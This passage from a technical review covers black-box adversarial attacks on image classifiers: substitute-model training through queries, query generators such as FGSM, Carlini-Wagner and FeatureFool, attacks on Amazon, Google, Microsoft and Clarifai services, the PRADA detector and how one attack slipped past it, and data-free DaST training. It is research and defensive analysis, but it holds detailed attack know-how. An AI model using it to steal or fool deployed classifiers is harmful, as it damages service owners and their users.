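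*Transferability in Machine Learning* extended the attack to services from Amazon and Google. Both services trained classifiers on MNIST with accuracies of about 92%, so roughly 8% of the test images would count as successes without any perturbation. The attack started from 100 MNIST test images and again ended by applying FGSM with ε = 0.3 to 10,000 images. For the substitute, the team tried both a neural network and logistic regression, a linear model that takes much less computation to train.

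| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with two refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The best-known misclassification rates, 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google, come from logistic regression substitutes trained with 800 queries. According to Amazon's documentation, its model was also a logistic regression, so the substitute had the same form as the target. The authors note that such shallow models are especially vulnerable to adversarial examples. Google did not disclose its method.

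### How far do these results carry?

The success rate depends heavily on the perturbation budget and the target. Papernot and colleagues also used a substitute to attack an MNIST network of the same architecture that they had trained themselves. FGSM fooled this network 22.35% of the time at ε = 0.25 and about 85% at ε = 0.5. Juuti and colleagues got a similar result when they replicated the attack on MNIST with a budget of 64/255, or about 0.25. FGSM examples made from the seed images succeeded 24.4% of the time, compared with 7.5% for random perturbations of similar size. Their replication used 102,400 queries, so extra queries did not make up for a smaller budget.

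Juuti and colleagues also measured how much the augmentation adds. With 100 MNIST seeds and no synthetic images, the substitute had an agreement score of 40.0% and its targeted BIM examples succeeded 1.2% of the time. With 102,400 queries, these figures rose to 95.1% and 10.6%. But the original recipe trains the substitute for only ten passes over the data in each round. When Juuti and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the number of passes, and added dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), the seeds alone gave an agreement score of 82.9% and a targeted success rate of 6.5%. Much of the augmentation's apparent benefit on MNIST may therefore come from starting with an undertrained substitute.

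More complex images are harder to learn from so few seeds. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic sign images in 43 classes, Papernot and colleagues used 500 or 1,000 seeds. Their substitutes were 60% to 71% accurate, and their non-targeted success rates were 64.24% to 69.03% at ε = 0.3. (They had rescaled these images by their standard deviation, so this ε is not directly comparable with the one for MNIST.) Kariyappa and colleagues started from 100 seeds, about two per class, and their substitute was only 12.80% accurate, which they attribute to queries that stay too closely correlated with the seeds.

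Part of the gap may also come from how the researchers split the data. GTSRB contains up to 30 photographs of the same physical sign. Juuti and colleagues kept them together when separating the attacker's images from the test images, and they report that Papernot and colleagues did not. With this stricter split and ten seeds per class, the original method reached an agreement score of only 16.9% after about 110,000 queries.

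### Tuning the substitute's training

Papernot and colleagues used their own MNIST target to study the attacker's choices. Changing the step size λ moved the substitute's accuracy by no more than 3% but had a larger effect on transfer. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 cut the success rate from 22.35% to 10.82% at ε = 0.25. At ε = 0.5, the rate fell by only about three points.

Reversing the sign of λ every few rounds helped more. With a reversal every three rounds, a neural-network substitute's agreement with a neural-network target rose from 78.01% to 89.28%. The paper suggests that repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of their valid range, where clipping cancels the change. The sign problem described above could also explain the gain, because if the printed formula moves images away from the boundary, reversing the sign moves them back towards it. The reported experiments do not distinguish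 between the two explanations.

The other refinement limits the number of queries. After σ normal augmentations, the attacker picks only κ images at random in each round and augments those. The total falls from *n* · 2^ρ to

*n* · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ)

With 100 seeds, σ = 3 and κ = 400, six augmentations took 2,000 queries instead of 6,400. This technique is called reservoir sampling, after the method for drawing the random images. Combined with the sign reversal, it gave 82.90% agreement with the neural-network target, still above the plain method's 78.01%. The combination did worse than the plain method against a support vector machine (77.22% versus 79.68%) and a decision tree (48.62% versus 62.75%). Against Google, the refinements raised the success rate of the logistic regression substitute while using fewer queries, but lowered that of the neural network substitute.

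Papernot and colleagues conclude that the substitute's architecture has a "limited impact" on transfer, which seems too strong for ε = 0.4. At that value, six substitutes with convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in the image, had transfer rates of 61% to 76%, while three without them had rates of 43% to 54%. The gap narrowed at larger values of ε, and all the architectures that differed from the target's levelled off between 72% and 80%.

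Continuing to augment the training data after the substitute's accuracy levelled off brought gains of 3% to 9% for ε up to 0.3 and slight losses for ε of 0.4 or more.

### FGSM against the saliency-map attack

Papernot and colleagues also compared two evaluation attacks. FGSM changes every pixel a little, while the saliency-map attack changes a few pixels a lot. For a chosen wrong class, the saliency-map attack finds pixels that raise the probability of that class and lower the combined probability of all the others. It scores each pixel by multiplying the sizes of these two effects, then changes the highest-scoring pixels first.

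The attack normally stops once the model predicts the chosen class, but for this comparison the authors made it continue until it had changed a fixed share of the pixels. This pushed the inputs past the substitute's decision boundary, much as Carlini-Wagner does with a large κ. Raising the share of changed pixels from 7.14% to 28.57% raised the average success rate against the target from 14.70% to 55.53%. Changing each selected pixel by 0.7 instead of 1 roughly halved the success rate.

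To compare the attacks, the authors fixed the total change over all pixels, so FGSM with ε = 0.4 was matched with a saliency map attack that changes 40% of the pixels by 1. The success rates were similar, with some substitutes doing better with FGSM and others with the saliency map. However, the result depends on the chosen norm. On a 784-pixel image, ignoring clipping, the FGSM change has an L2 norm of 11.2 and the saliency map change has one of 17.7. With equal L2 budgets, FGSM could have made a larger change.

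### Do the gradients really match?

The evidence that the substitute's gradients correlate with the target's comes from an appendix, in which Papernot and colleagues compare the signs of the two models' loss gradients. For each pixel, let *p* be the share of images on which the substitute's sign is positive, *q* the same share for the target, and *r* the share on which both are positive. If the two models' signs were independent, *r* would be close to *pq*. The test adds up the deviations over all pixels, with *N* the number of images:

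χ² = Σ (*rN* − *pqN*)² / (*pqN*)

Two sets of random signs scored 596, while the substitutes scored between 61,403 and 88,813, so the paper rejects independence with great confidence. The test treats pixels as independent, which neighbouring pixels are not, but the difference in scores is far too large to be explained by dependence between pixels.

A higher score did not mean better transfer. At ε = 0.4, the substitute with the lowest score, which had the same architecture as the target, had the highest success rate in the comparison, 75.74%, compared with 61.17% for the substitute with the highest score.

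A simpler count, how often the two models' gradient signs matched at each pixel, was more informative. Random signs would match about half the time at every pixel. The substitute and target matched more often near the centre of the image, where the digit is, and matches became more frequent over the augmentation rounds. Substitutes with lower transfer had fewer pixels with frequent matches. This suggests that the extra queries improve the direction of the substitute's gradient as well as its labels, although a correlation across a handful of substitutes cannot prove that matching signs cause the transfer.

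### Keeping clean images in the training set

In Algorithm 1 the seeds remain in the training set, but after six augmentations they make up only one image in 64. In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, Hosseini and colleagues let the attacker directly control the balance between seeds and generated images. They update one substitute continuously instead of retraining it from scratch and generate new adversarial examples from its current weights.

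Early in training, the substitute is so inaccurate that its adversarial examples do not lie near the target's decision boundaries, so having the target label them wastes queries. Hosseini and colleagues therefore trained on clean images alone for 50 passes. For the next 100 passes, they alternated between clean images and adversarial examples labelled by the target, to preserve the substitute's accuracy on clean images.

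They do not report how much accuracy or transfer the alternation preserves. Their main attack results come from a version that uses only the clean phase and never queries the target. When the substitute was trained on 100 labelled MNIST digits, targeted examples that changed 10% of the pixels transferred to a neural network 66% of the time. Changing 20% raised the rate to 78%. The attacker sent only examples that had already fooled the substitute, so these rates are not comparable with those of Papernot and colleagues. Still, an attacker with a hundred well-chosen real images may have a useful substitute before making any queries, so a training attack has to improve on that.

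## Which attack generates the most useful queries?

Papernot and colleagues made their synthetic queries with one kind of gradient step. Two later studies kept most of the attack fixed and varied the query generator, the procedure that produces images for the target to label. In *CloudLeak*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020) wanted a working copy of a commercial service, so they measured the substitute's test accuracy. Juuti and colleagues measured agreement and transfer. A generator can do very well on one of these measures and very badly on another.

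### Five generators against four services

Yu and colleagues begin with a substitute that already has weights from training on a large public image collection. Each round of their loop then has four steps:

1. Draw a fresh batch of natural images from the target's subject area.
2. Run the generator on the current substitute to perturb each image.
3. Send the perturbed images to the target and record its answers.
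4. Retrain the last layers of the substitute on those answers, leaving the earlier layers as they were.

Jacobian-based augmentation repeatedly perturbs a few seed images, but in the study each query uses a new natural image. The attacker therefore needs thousands of real images and could also send them unchanged, which is the study's baseline, called random images. The other four query generators are PGD, the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner, and two attacks that work on the network's internal activations.

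The first of these, FeatureAdversary, takes a source image and a guide image from another class. It changes the source, within a limit on each pixel, until the activations at some inner layer resemble those of the guide. FeatureFool is Yu and colleagues' own attack. It solves

minimise *d*(*x′*, *x*) + *c* · max(*D*(φ(*x′*), φ(*g*)) − *D*(φ(*x′*), φ(*x*)) + *M*, 0)

Here *g* is the guide image, φ gives the activations, *d* and *D* are distances between images and between activations, and *c* is a weight. The second term falls to zero once the activations of *x′* are closer to the guide's than to the source's by a margin *M*. *M* controls how far the attack goes, much as κ does in Carlini-Wagner.

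The table gives the substitute's accuracy on test images, with the target's own accuracy in brackets.

| Service | Queries | Random images | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | FeatureAdversary | FeatureFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, traffic signs (77.93%) | 430 | 10.21% | 10.49% | 12.10% | 11.64% | 15.96% |
| | 1,290 | 45.30% | 59.91% | 61.25% | 49.25% | 66.91% |
| | 2,150 | 70.03% | 72.20% | 74.94% | 71.30% | 76.05% |
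| Microsoft, flowers (90.69%) | 510 | 26.27% | 27.84% | 29.41% | 28.14% | 31.86% |
| | 1,530 | 64.02% | 68.14% | 69.22% | 68.63% | 72.35% |
| | 2,550 | 79.22% | 83.24% | 89.20% | 84.12% | 88.14% |
| Clarifai, offensive images (92.10%) | 500 | 65.10% | 66.20% | 71.50% | 66.20% | 76.20% |
| | 1,000 | 72.30% | 74.90% | 85.10% | 75.00% | 87.10% |
| | 1,500 | 76.10% | 78.50% | 89.70% | 80.20% | 91.60% |
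| Face++, emotions (72.10%) | 680 | 26.10% | 30.19% | 42.08% | 37.05% | 44.00% |
| | 1,360 | 43.14% | 50.19% | 67.23% | 60.29% | 65.33% |
| | 2,000 | 58.10% | 62.00% | 71.19% | 64.10% | 70.76% |

All four attacks beat random images in every row, and Carlini-Wagner always beats PGD. FeatureFool comes first in nine of the twelve rows. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the confidence settings κ and *M*, which let the attacker place a query close to a decision boundary, whereas PGD keeps perturbing the image until it has used its budget. This fits the earlier two-pixel example, where the point on the substitute's boundary corrected the substitute and the point well past it did not. FeatureFool falls behind Carlini-Wagner on the flower service at 2,550 queries, and they suspect this is because its larger perturbations pollute the training set.

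These figures measure accuracy on ordinary photographs, not transfer. The two can differ widely, as they did for Zhou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 substitute, so an attacker who wants adversarial examples can't use these figures to choose a generator.

Some of the gaps are also too small to mean much. The flower test set has 1,020 images, so Carlini-Wagner's lead over PGD at 1,530 queries is only 11 images. Yu and colleagues report a second set of results for FeatureFool on traffic signs, apparently with the same substitute architecture and the same budgets. Accuracy in the second set is 62.75% at 1,290 queries and 74.25% at 2,150, which is 4.2 and 1.8 points lower than in the table. A difference of one or two points between generators could easily be noise. Carlini-Wagner's lead over PGD on the Clarifai and Face++ services, 10 and 17 points at the middle budget, is less likely to be noise.

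The random baseline also varies between services. Yu and colleagues trained a flower classifier on Google's service with the same data and attacked it with 2,550 queries. FeatureFool again gave 88.14%, close to the target's 89.22%, but random images gave only 60.10%, 19 points less than against Microsoft's equally good classifier. It is unclear why. FeatureFool's advantage on the same flowers is therefore 9 points on Microsoft's service and 28 on Google's.

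Jacobian-based augmentation reached 81.76% on the Microsoft flower service with 2,550 queries. That puts it between random images and PGD.

### Does the lead shrink as the budget grows?

In Yu and colleagues' table, the lead of adversarial queries over random images widens between the smallest and the middle query budget for all four attacks on all four services. After that it narrows on traffic signs and emotions, but for Carlini-Wagner on flowers it keeps growing, from 3.14 points to 5.20 and then 9.98. This only partly matches their statement that the advantage shrinks as the number of queries rises.

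The lead must eventually shrink if random images can also bring the substitute up to the target's level, because a substitute trained on the target's answers can't do much better than the target. On traffic signs, this has nearly happened by 2,150 queries. After only a few hundred queries, the substitute is so poor that its adversarial examples carry little information about the target. The benefit should therefore be largest at some middle budget, which seems to depend on the task.

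### The boundary argument

Researchers usually justify adversarial queries by saying that labels near a decision boundary are the most informative. Yu and colleagues give a simplified version of this argument for a linear target with two classes. In a space of *p* pixels, the target's boundary is a hyperplane, and *p* points in general position on it determine it. Points drawn at random from the whole space almost never lie on the boundary, so the attacker would need many more of them.

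The attacker has no points on the target's boundary. The generator runs on the substitute, so it finds the substitute's boundary.

In the two-pixel example, the substitute's boundary is the line 3*a* + *b* = 2, and the target's is *a* + *b* = 1.05. If the attacker sends many points along the substitute's boundary, the target labels (0.4, 0.8) as A and (0.6, 0.2) as B, and the label changes at (0.475, 0.575), where the lines cross. The attacker learns only that one point of the target's boundary, not its slope, however many points they send.

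Probability access does not solve this. If the target turns its score *t* into a probability with the logistic function, the attacker can recover *t* exactly at every queried point. But a target with the score *t* + 5*s*, where *s* is the substitute's score, would return the same probabilities everywhere on the substitute's boundary, because *s* is zero there. Any three points that do not lie on one line would determine the target's score, wherever they are, so in this idealised case random points are better than boundary points.

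The loop works in practice because the substitute is retrained after each round. Retraining moves the substitute's boundary, so the next batch lies along a different line and crosses the target's boundary somewhere else. If the substitute is improving, the two boundaries also get closer, and the queries land nearer to where they should be according to Yu and colleagues' argument. This would explain why the lead over random images grows at first.

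With more than two classes there is a further question of which part of the boundary to query. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes a successor to CloudLeak called BEST, which queries "uncertain examples". *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (2023) objects that such examples only describe the junction where the classes meet, and proposes to climb the entropy of the substitute's prediction instead:

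*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ + α · sign(∇*H*(*x*ₙ)), where *H*(*x*) = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

The sum runs over the classes, and *p*ₖ is the probability the substitute assigns to class *k*. The entropy *H* is zero when one class has probability 1, and about 0.69 halfway between two classes, where each has probability 0.5. It is highest at the junction, where all classes are equally likely, reaching about 2.30 for ten classes. The method can therefore cover the rest of the boundary only if it stops increasing *H* early enough.

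The idea that attackers do best by querying near the boundary is still common. *CITED* (2026), which presents a defence for models that classify the nodes of a graph, explicitly assumes that attackers choose their queries this way. The measurements on image classifiers only partly support the idea.

### Generators judged by agreement and transfer

Juuti and colleagues compared five ways of making synthetic queries from labelled images:

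- Non-targeted FGSM takes one step on the substitute away from the image's current class.
- Non-targeted BIM, which they call I-FGSM, splits that step into smaller ones.
- T-RND with FGSM chooses another class at random and steps towards it.
- T-RND with BIM does the same in smaller steps.
- COLOR does not use the substitute. It makes a grey image brighter or darker at random, and shifts each colour channel of a colour image by a random amount that is the same for every pixel.

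T-RND was introduced because repeated non-targeted steps tend to move towards the same nearby class and produce overlapping images. Choosing the target class at random sends the queries in more directions.

The attacker had ten natural seeds per class and label access. In all five cases, Juuti and colleagues tuned the substitute's training by cross-validation, used a step of 25.5/255 per round, and ran BIM with ε = 64/255 on the finished substitute. Agreement is their class-averaged score on natural test images, and the transfer columns show the share of crafted examples that fooled the target in the intended way.

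| Data set and queries | Generator | Agreement | Targeted transfer | Non-targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 102,400 | Non-targeted FGSM | 96.0% | 28.3% | 77.0% |
| | Non-targeted BIM | 95.9% | 27.7% | 68.4% |
| | T-RND with FGSM | 96.8% | 32.9% | about 77% |
| | T-RND with BIM | 96.7% | 32.6% | 82.6% |
| | COLOR | 88.9% | 6.4% | 27.0% |
| GTSRB traffic signs, about 110,000 | Non-targeted FGSM | 39.6% | 59.3% | 100% |
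| | Non-targeted BIM | 45.2% | 51.8% | 100% |
| | T-RND with FGSM | 26.1% | 59.5% | 100% |
| | T-RND with BIM | 50.8% | 76.3% | 100% |
| | COLOR | 63.9% | 9.5% | 98.4% |

On traffic signs, COLOR has the highest agreement, 13 points above the next best, but by far the lowest targeted transfer, so the most useful choice on this data set depends on which measure matters. Juuti and colleagues think COLOR helps agreement because photographs of signs differ a great deal in contrast, so random colour shifts may bring the attacker's few images closer to the target's training images. The boundary argument does not easily explain this result, since COLOR does not search for a boundary.

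On digits, the four gradient-based generators are nearly tied on agreement, and choosing the target class at random adds about 4.5 points of targeted transfer. On traffic signs, T-RND with BIM, which combines the random class with smaller steps, adds 17 points of targeted transfer over plain FGSM. The random class alone adds only 0.2 points, and the smaller steps alone subtract 7.5. T-RND with FGSM reaches 26.1% agreement, lower than the 32.0% from training on the seeds alone. Non-targeted transfer doesn't distinguish the generators here, because almost every example succeeds with all of them.

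The comparison is flawed because Juuti and colleagues let non-targeted generators double the image set in each round but let T-RND and COLOR quadruple it. Starting from 100 digits, the non-targeted generators need ten rounds to reach 102,400 images, while T-RND and COLOR need five. The substitutes therefore differ not only in the direction of the steps but also in how often they were retrained and how far their queries moved from the seeds.

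Tuning matters at least as much as the generator. On digits, the replication of Papernot and colleagues' recipe gave 10.6% targeted transfer. Better training with the same non-targeted FGSM queries raised this to 28.3%, switching to T-RND with BIM raised it to 32.6%, and a larger step of 64/255 raised it to 39.3%. On traffic signs, the same changes raised transfer from 41.1% to 59.3%, 76.3% and 84.8%. Better training added about 18 points on both data sets, while changing the generator added about 4 on digits and 17 on signs. The larger step lowered agreement on signs from 50.8% to 47.6%.

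The substitute's architecture can matter even more. Juuti and colleagues built MNIST targets and substitutes with one to five layers and tested every pairing using non-targeted FGSM queries. Substitutes at least as complex as the target nearly always agreed well with it. Non-targeted transfer was worse in 19 of the 20 pairings where the substitute was simpler or more complex than the target, although in two of those the loss was below one percent.

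### Natural seeds for agreement, synthetic queries for transfer

Juuti and colleagues also trained substitutes on natural seeds alone, which indicates how many real images are needed to achieve what the synthetic queries do. In the table below, the rows with synthetic queries use T-RND with BIM at the smaller step.

| Training data, label access | Agreement | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 500 natural images | 93% | 16% |
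| MNIST, 100 natural and 102,300 synthetic images | 96.7% | 32.6% |
| GTSRB, 2,150 natural images | 47% | 25% |
| GTSRB, 430 natural and about 110,000 synthetic images | 50.8% | 76.3% |

On digits, 400 additional natural images raise agreement almost as much as 102,300 synthetic ones. On signs, 1,720 additional natural images bring agreement within 4 points of that reached with about 110,000 synthetic ones. Synthetic queries work better for targeted transfer, giving twice the rate of the additional natural images on digits and three times the rate on signs. Juuti and colleagues conclude that synthetic queries improve agreement less efficiently than natural images do, but that a suitable generator greatly improves transfer.

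Two details make the contrast harder to interpret. The final examples for the substitutes trained only on natural images came from a momentum variant of BIM, so the evaluation attack differs between the rows. The transfer tests also perturbed the same seeds that the attacker used to make the synthetic queries, so a substitute trained on those queries had already been fitted to the target's outputs in the region where the attack searches. An attacker who wanted to perturb new images might gain less from these queries.

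With natural seeds only, having the target model return probabilities instead of labels raised agreement by no more than 3 points. With 50 seeds per class, it raised targeted transfer from 16% to 20% on digits and from 25% to 35% on signs, and non-targeted transfer on digits from 48% to 65%.

Juuti and colleagues compared the five generators only with label access. The ranking might change if the target model also returned probabilities, since the most informative query in the two-pixel example depended on the type of access.

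### Tests at equal budgets since 2025

A fair comparison of generators requires the same target, starting images and number of queries, which few published attacks share. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that only a small fraction make the same assumptions about what the attacker knows. Transfer is the hardest result to compare because the papers that report it use different attack algorithms and perturbation limits ranging from 0.01 to 0.9.

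Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) ran the most direct test in *Attackers Can Do Better*. They attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers with label access: a small network called SimpleNet, a larger ResNet-34 trained from scratch, and a ResNet-34 that started from ImageNet weights. The attacker had 45,000 images generated by Stable Diffusion and a pre-trained ResNet-18 as the substitute. The adversarial queries came from DeepFool, which looks for a very small change that moves an image across the decision boundary. The alternative was active learning, which leaves the images unchanged and uses the substitute to rank them by how useful they would be as queries.

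The table shows the change in agreement, in percentage points, relative to the same number of randomly chosen images. Active learning has no entry at 45,000 because that budget covers the whole collection.

| Queries | SimpleNet, DeepFool | SimpleNet, active learning | ResNet-34 from scratch, DeepFool | ResNet-34 from scratch, active learning | Pre-trained ResNet-34, DeepFool | Pre-trained ResNet-34, active learning |
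|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.83 | −1.77 | −0.49 | +1.92 | −2.32 | +1.08 |
| 5,000 | −3.02 | −0.16 | +0.94 | +3.14 | −3.22 | −2.15 |
| 10,000 | −3.79 | +3.28 | +2.84 | +5.15 | −0.19 | +4.98 |
| 20,000 | −1.16 | +1.23 | +0.29 | +2.60 | +2.98 | +4.46 |
| 45,000 | −1.05 | – | +0.90 | – | +0.54 | – |

DeepFool queries did worse than random images in 9 of 15 cases, and never gained more than 3 points. Active learning did better in 9 of 12. Combining the two beat random images in 9 of 15 cases, and the largest gain was 5.58 points, against the pre-trained target at 20,000 queries. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that these techniques help most from about 10,000 queries, and that with fewer, the substitute is too weak to identify valuable images.

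Against the pre-trained target, randomly chosen images gave 72.14% agreement with 5,000 queries but 69.16% with 20,000. More data should not make the substitute worse, so this drop reflects noise, and differences of 3 points in either direction are weak evidence. The table does rule out a large and dependable benefit, at least for DeepFool on this task.

This seems to contradict CloudLeak, where adversarial queries beat random images in every comparison, at budgets of up to 2,550 queries. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Yu and colleagues used real images and retrained only the last layers of the substitute. Two of their tasks had 43 and 102 classes, so a few hundred random images would give only a handful per class. On CIFAR-10, a pre-trained substitute already reaches about 66% agreement with 1,000 random synthetic images. Yu and colleagues also measured accuracy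 rather than agreement, though the two moved together in Oliynyk and colleagues' experiment. No study has varied these factors one at a time.

Oliynyk and colleagues also measured transfer, using DeepFool as the evaluation attack, and found rates of only 0% to 16%. They suspect that DeepFool's changes are too small to transfer, which was also the problem with Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0 in the two-pixel example. The result is therefore little evidence of how well DeepFool works as a training attack.

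### The images may matter more than the attack

In the same experiments, the choice of starting images had a much larger effect than the use of DeepFool. Against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, 1,000 random queries gave 82.50% agreement when the images came from CIFAR-10 itself. They gave 71.49% with CINIC-10, a harder collection with the same classes, and 66.32% with the Stable Diffusion images. At 10,000 queries the figures were 91.01%, 84.69% and 73.40%. Moving from generated to real images of the same classes raised agreement by 5 to 11 points, and using the original data added another 6 to 11.

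*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) reports an even larger gap between sources of images. With 5,000 queries against a CIFAR-10 classifier, images from a diffusion model gave a substitute accuracy of 81.58%, compared with 12.57% for an earlier method called DisGuide. But methods like DisGuide train their own image generator during the attack, which takes far more queries, so their low accuracy at 5,000 queries mostly reflects how early they are in training.

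A method that deliberately uses images far from the boundary also did well. *INVERSENET* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measures the perturbation needed to make the substitute misclassify each public image, and selects the images that need the largest. It then uses the target's outputs on these images to train a second network to generate a typical image of each class. Variations on those typical images become the last batch of queries.

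With label access and 10,000 queries, this gave 93.2% agreement on MNIST, 86.1% on GTSRB and 75.4% on CIFAR-10. At every budget Gong and colleagues tested, agreement was higher than with Jacobian-based augmentation or with two methods that select natural images. They attribute the advantage to queries that resemble the target's training data.

Their ablation weakens that explanation, since removing the last batch of queries lowered the score by only about 2 points. Much of the gain may come from the initial public images, which they chose to cover the collection as widely as possible. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that good queries must lie near a boundary. Together with COLOR's result on traffic signs, it suggests that agreement on natural images depends most on whether the queries resemble those images. Closeness to the boundary may still matter for transfer,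 where the final examples are themselves unusual images near a boundary, but neither Gong and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues measured that.

### What each generator costs in detection

A generator that needs 100,000 queries is of little use if the service blocks the attacker after 500. Juuti and colleagues built PRADA, a detector that measures the distances between one client's successive queries rather than checking each image separately.

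For each new query, the detector finds the nearest earlier query that the target put in the same class and records the L2 distance between them. To save memory, it compares the new query with only a growing subset of the earlier ones. Distances between randomly chosen points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution, and Juuti and colleagues found that distances between ordinary image queries are also close to normal. Synthetic queries made with a fixed step produce many nearly identical distances, which appear as spikes in the distribution.

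Once it has more than 100 distances, the detector discards outliers more than three standard deviations from the mean and computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic:

*W* = (Σ *a*ᵢ*d*₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)²

Here *d*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest distance, *d̄* is the mean distance, and the constants *a*ᵢ come from the expected values of a sorted normal sample. *W* is close to 1 when the distances are normally distributed and falls as they depart from normality. The detector raises an alarm when *W* drops below a threshold that the defender sets.

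The table shows how many queries each attack made before the alarm. Line search, the older method from the previous section, starts from random images.

| Target and threshold | Line search | Jacobian-based augmentation | T-RND with BIM | COLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.95 | 5,560 | 120 | 140 | not tested |
| MNIST, 0.96 | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not tested |
| GTSRB, 0.87 | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
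| GTSRB, 0.90 | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| GTSRB, 0.94 | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

Juuti and colleagues report a 100% detection rate with no false alarms for the attacks that existed before theirs (the first two columns). Their own T-RND attack went undetected on traffic signs at the two lower thresholds. The highest threshold, 0.94, detects it with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, but that rate excludes one kind of ordinary client, a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. Such cars trigger many false alarms at this threshold, so some services could not use it.

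The attacker sends the natural seeds first, 100 for digits and 430 for signs. When the detector catches an attack, it usually does so soon after the first synthetic queries. If the service then stops answering, the attacker keeps little more than a substitute trained on the seeds, which had only 16.9% targeted transfer on signs. Random natural images are less likely to raise the alarm, since Juuti and colleagues used them to simulate ordinary clients when they checked for false alarms. Later experiments by Yu and colleagues and by Gong and colleagues found that detection varies with the method used to generate queries.

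## How are substitutes trained when the attacker has no data?

An attacker without natural images can train a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into images, and send its output to the target. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Without real images, the second network has nothing to compare the generated images with, so the generator learns from the disagreement between the substitute and the target instead.

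The term "data-free" describes only how these methods train the substitute. Researchers still perturb real test images to make the final adversarial examples.

### The DaST algorithm

Zhou and colleagues presented DaST as the first method that trains a substitute for adversarial attacks without any real images. It repeats four steps on batches of images:

1. The generator receives a random vector and a randomly chosen class *n*, and produces an image *x̂*.
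2. The attacker sends *x̂* to the target and records the answer.
3. The attacker updates the substitute to bring its output on *x̂* closer to the target's.
4. The attacker updates the generator so that its next images cause more disagreement.

Let *d*(*x̂*) be the distance between the two models' outputs. With probability access, it is the Euclidean distance between their lists of probabilities. With label access, it is the cross-entropy −log *p*ₖ, where *k* is the target's label and *p*ₖ is the probability the substitute gives to that class. The two losses are

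substitute: *d*(*x̂*)

generator: *e*^(−*d*(*x̂*)) − α log *p*ₙ

The first part of the generator's loss falls as disagreement grows. Zhou and colleagues chose the exponential to keep training stable. The second part, the label-control term (α = 0.2), falls as the substitute becomes more confident that *x̂* belongs to the requested class *n*. Without this term, the generator may produce images from only a few classes, and the substitute would learn little about the others. The generator also has a separate branch of layers for each class, followed by layers that all classes share.

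With label access and a single image, *e*^(−*d*) is *p*ₖ, so the generator's loss becomes *p*ₖ − 0.2 log *p*ₙ. If the target's label differs from the requested class *n*, the loss approaches zero as the substitute becomes certain of *n* and therefore confidently wrong about the target's label. If the target also returns *n*, the loss is *p*ₙ − 0.2 log *p*ₙ, which has a minimum of about 0.52 at *p*ₙ = 0.2. Training therefore favours images that the substitute gets confidently wrong, followed by images it is unsure about.

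The attacker would ideally compute the label-control term from the target's output, but can't differentiate the target. Zhou and colleagues use the substitute's output instead, expecting the two models to become more alike during training. The disagreement term has the same problem, because *d* also depends on the target. An attacker can either treat the target's output as fixed and differentiate only the substitute's part, or estimate the target's part with extra queries, as Kariyappa and colleagues do in MAZE.

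DaST has no training attack. Step 4 resembles FGSM in that both follow the substitute's gradient to raise its loss, but step 4 changes the generator's weights instead of an image's pixels.

The printed algorithm ends when the substitute's accuracy and attack success stop rising. Measuring accuracy requires labelled test images, which an attacker with no data would not have.

### The Azure test and its cost

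The digit classifier that Zhou and colleagues hosted on Azure came from a Microsoft tutorial and had an accuracy of 91.93%, which is low for MNIST. As a baseline, they trained another substitute on the MNIST training set without using the target's outputs. The table shows the share of examples that fooled the target in the intended way. Non-targeted attacks start only from images that the target classifies correctly, and targeted attacks start only from images that it does not already assign to the chosen class.

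| Goal and evaluation attack | Baseline | DaST, probability access | DaST, label access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted FGSM | 77.96% | 96.83% | 98.21% |
| Non-targeted BIM | 66.25% | 96.42% | 98.35% |
| Non-targeted PGD | 59.23% | 90.63% | 96.97% |
| Targeted FGSM | 13.52% | 32.00% | 43.99% |
| Targeted BIM | 19.31% | 50.21% | 71.15% |
| Targeted PGD | 19.31% | 45.66% | 65.91% |

DaST beats the baseline by 18 to 52 points, so training on the target's answers worked better here than training on real digits with correct labels. This may be partly because the target is weak, so a network trained well on MNIST imitates it poorly.

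The success rate levelled off after 2 million queries with probability access and 20 million with label access. Twenty million is over 300 times the number of images in the MNIST training set. Zhou and colleagues argue that the queries are hard to trace because each one is a different image, but the attack would still be impractical against a service that charges for or limits queries.

### Adding a training attack to the generator

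Wang and colleagues kept DaST's basic contest between generator and substitute and made two changes. The first, diverse data generation, has three parts:

- The generator turns the requested class into a learned vector, and uses it to scale and shift the image at each of five layers. This replaces DaST's separate branches.
- A further network tries to recover the random vector and the class from the finished image. It can do so only if different inputs give visibly different images, so this discourages the generator from repeating itself.
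- A diversity loss lowers the similarity between the substitute's outputs for images of different classes.

The second change is adversarial substitute training, with PGD run on the current substitute. The target labels both the generated image *x̂* and the perturbed *x̂* + δ, so each generated image costs two queries. The substitute's loss becomes

*d*(*x̂*) + *d*(*x̂* + δ)

The target's answers on perturbed images also enter the generator's loss:

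*c*(*x̂*) + *c*(*x̂* + δ) + *L*_rec + *L*_div, where *c*(*x*) = *e*^(−*d*(*x*)) − log *p*ₙ(*x*)

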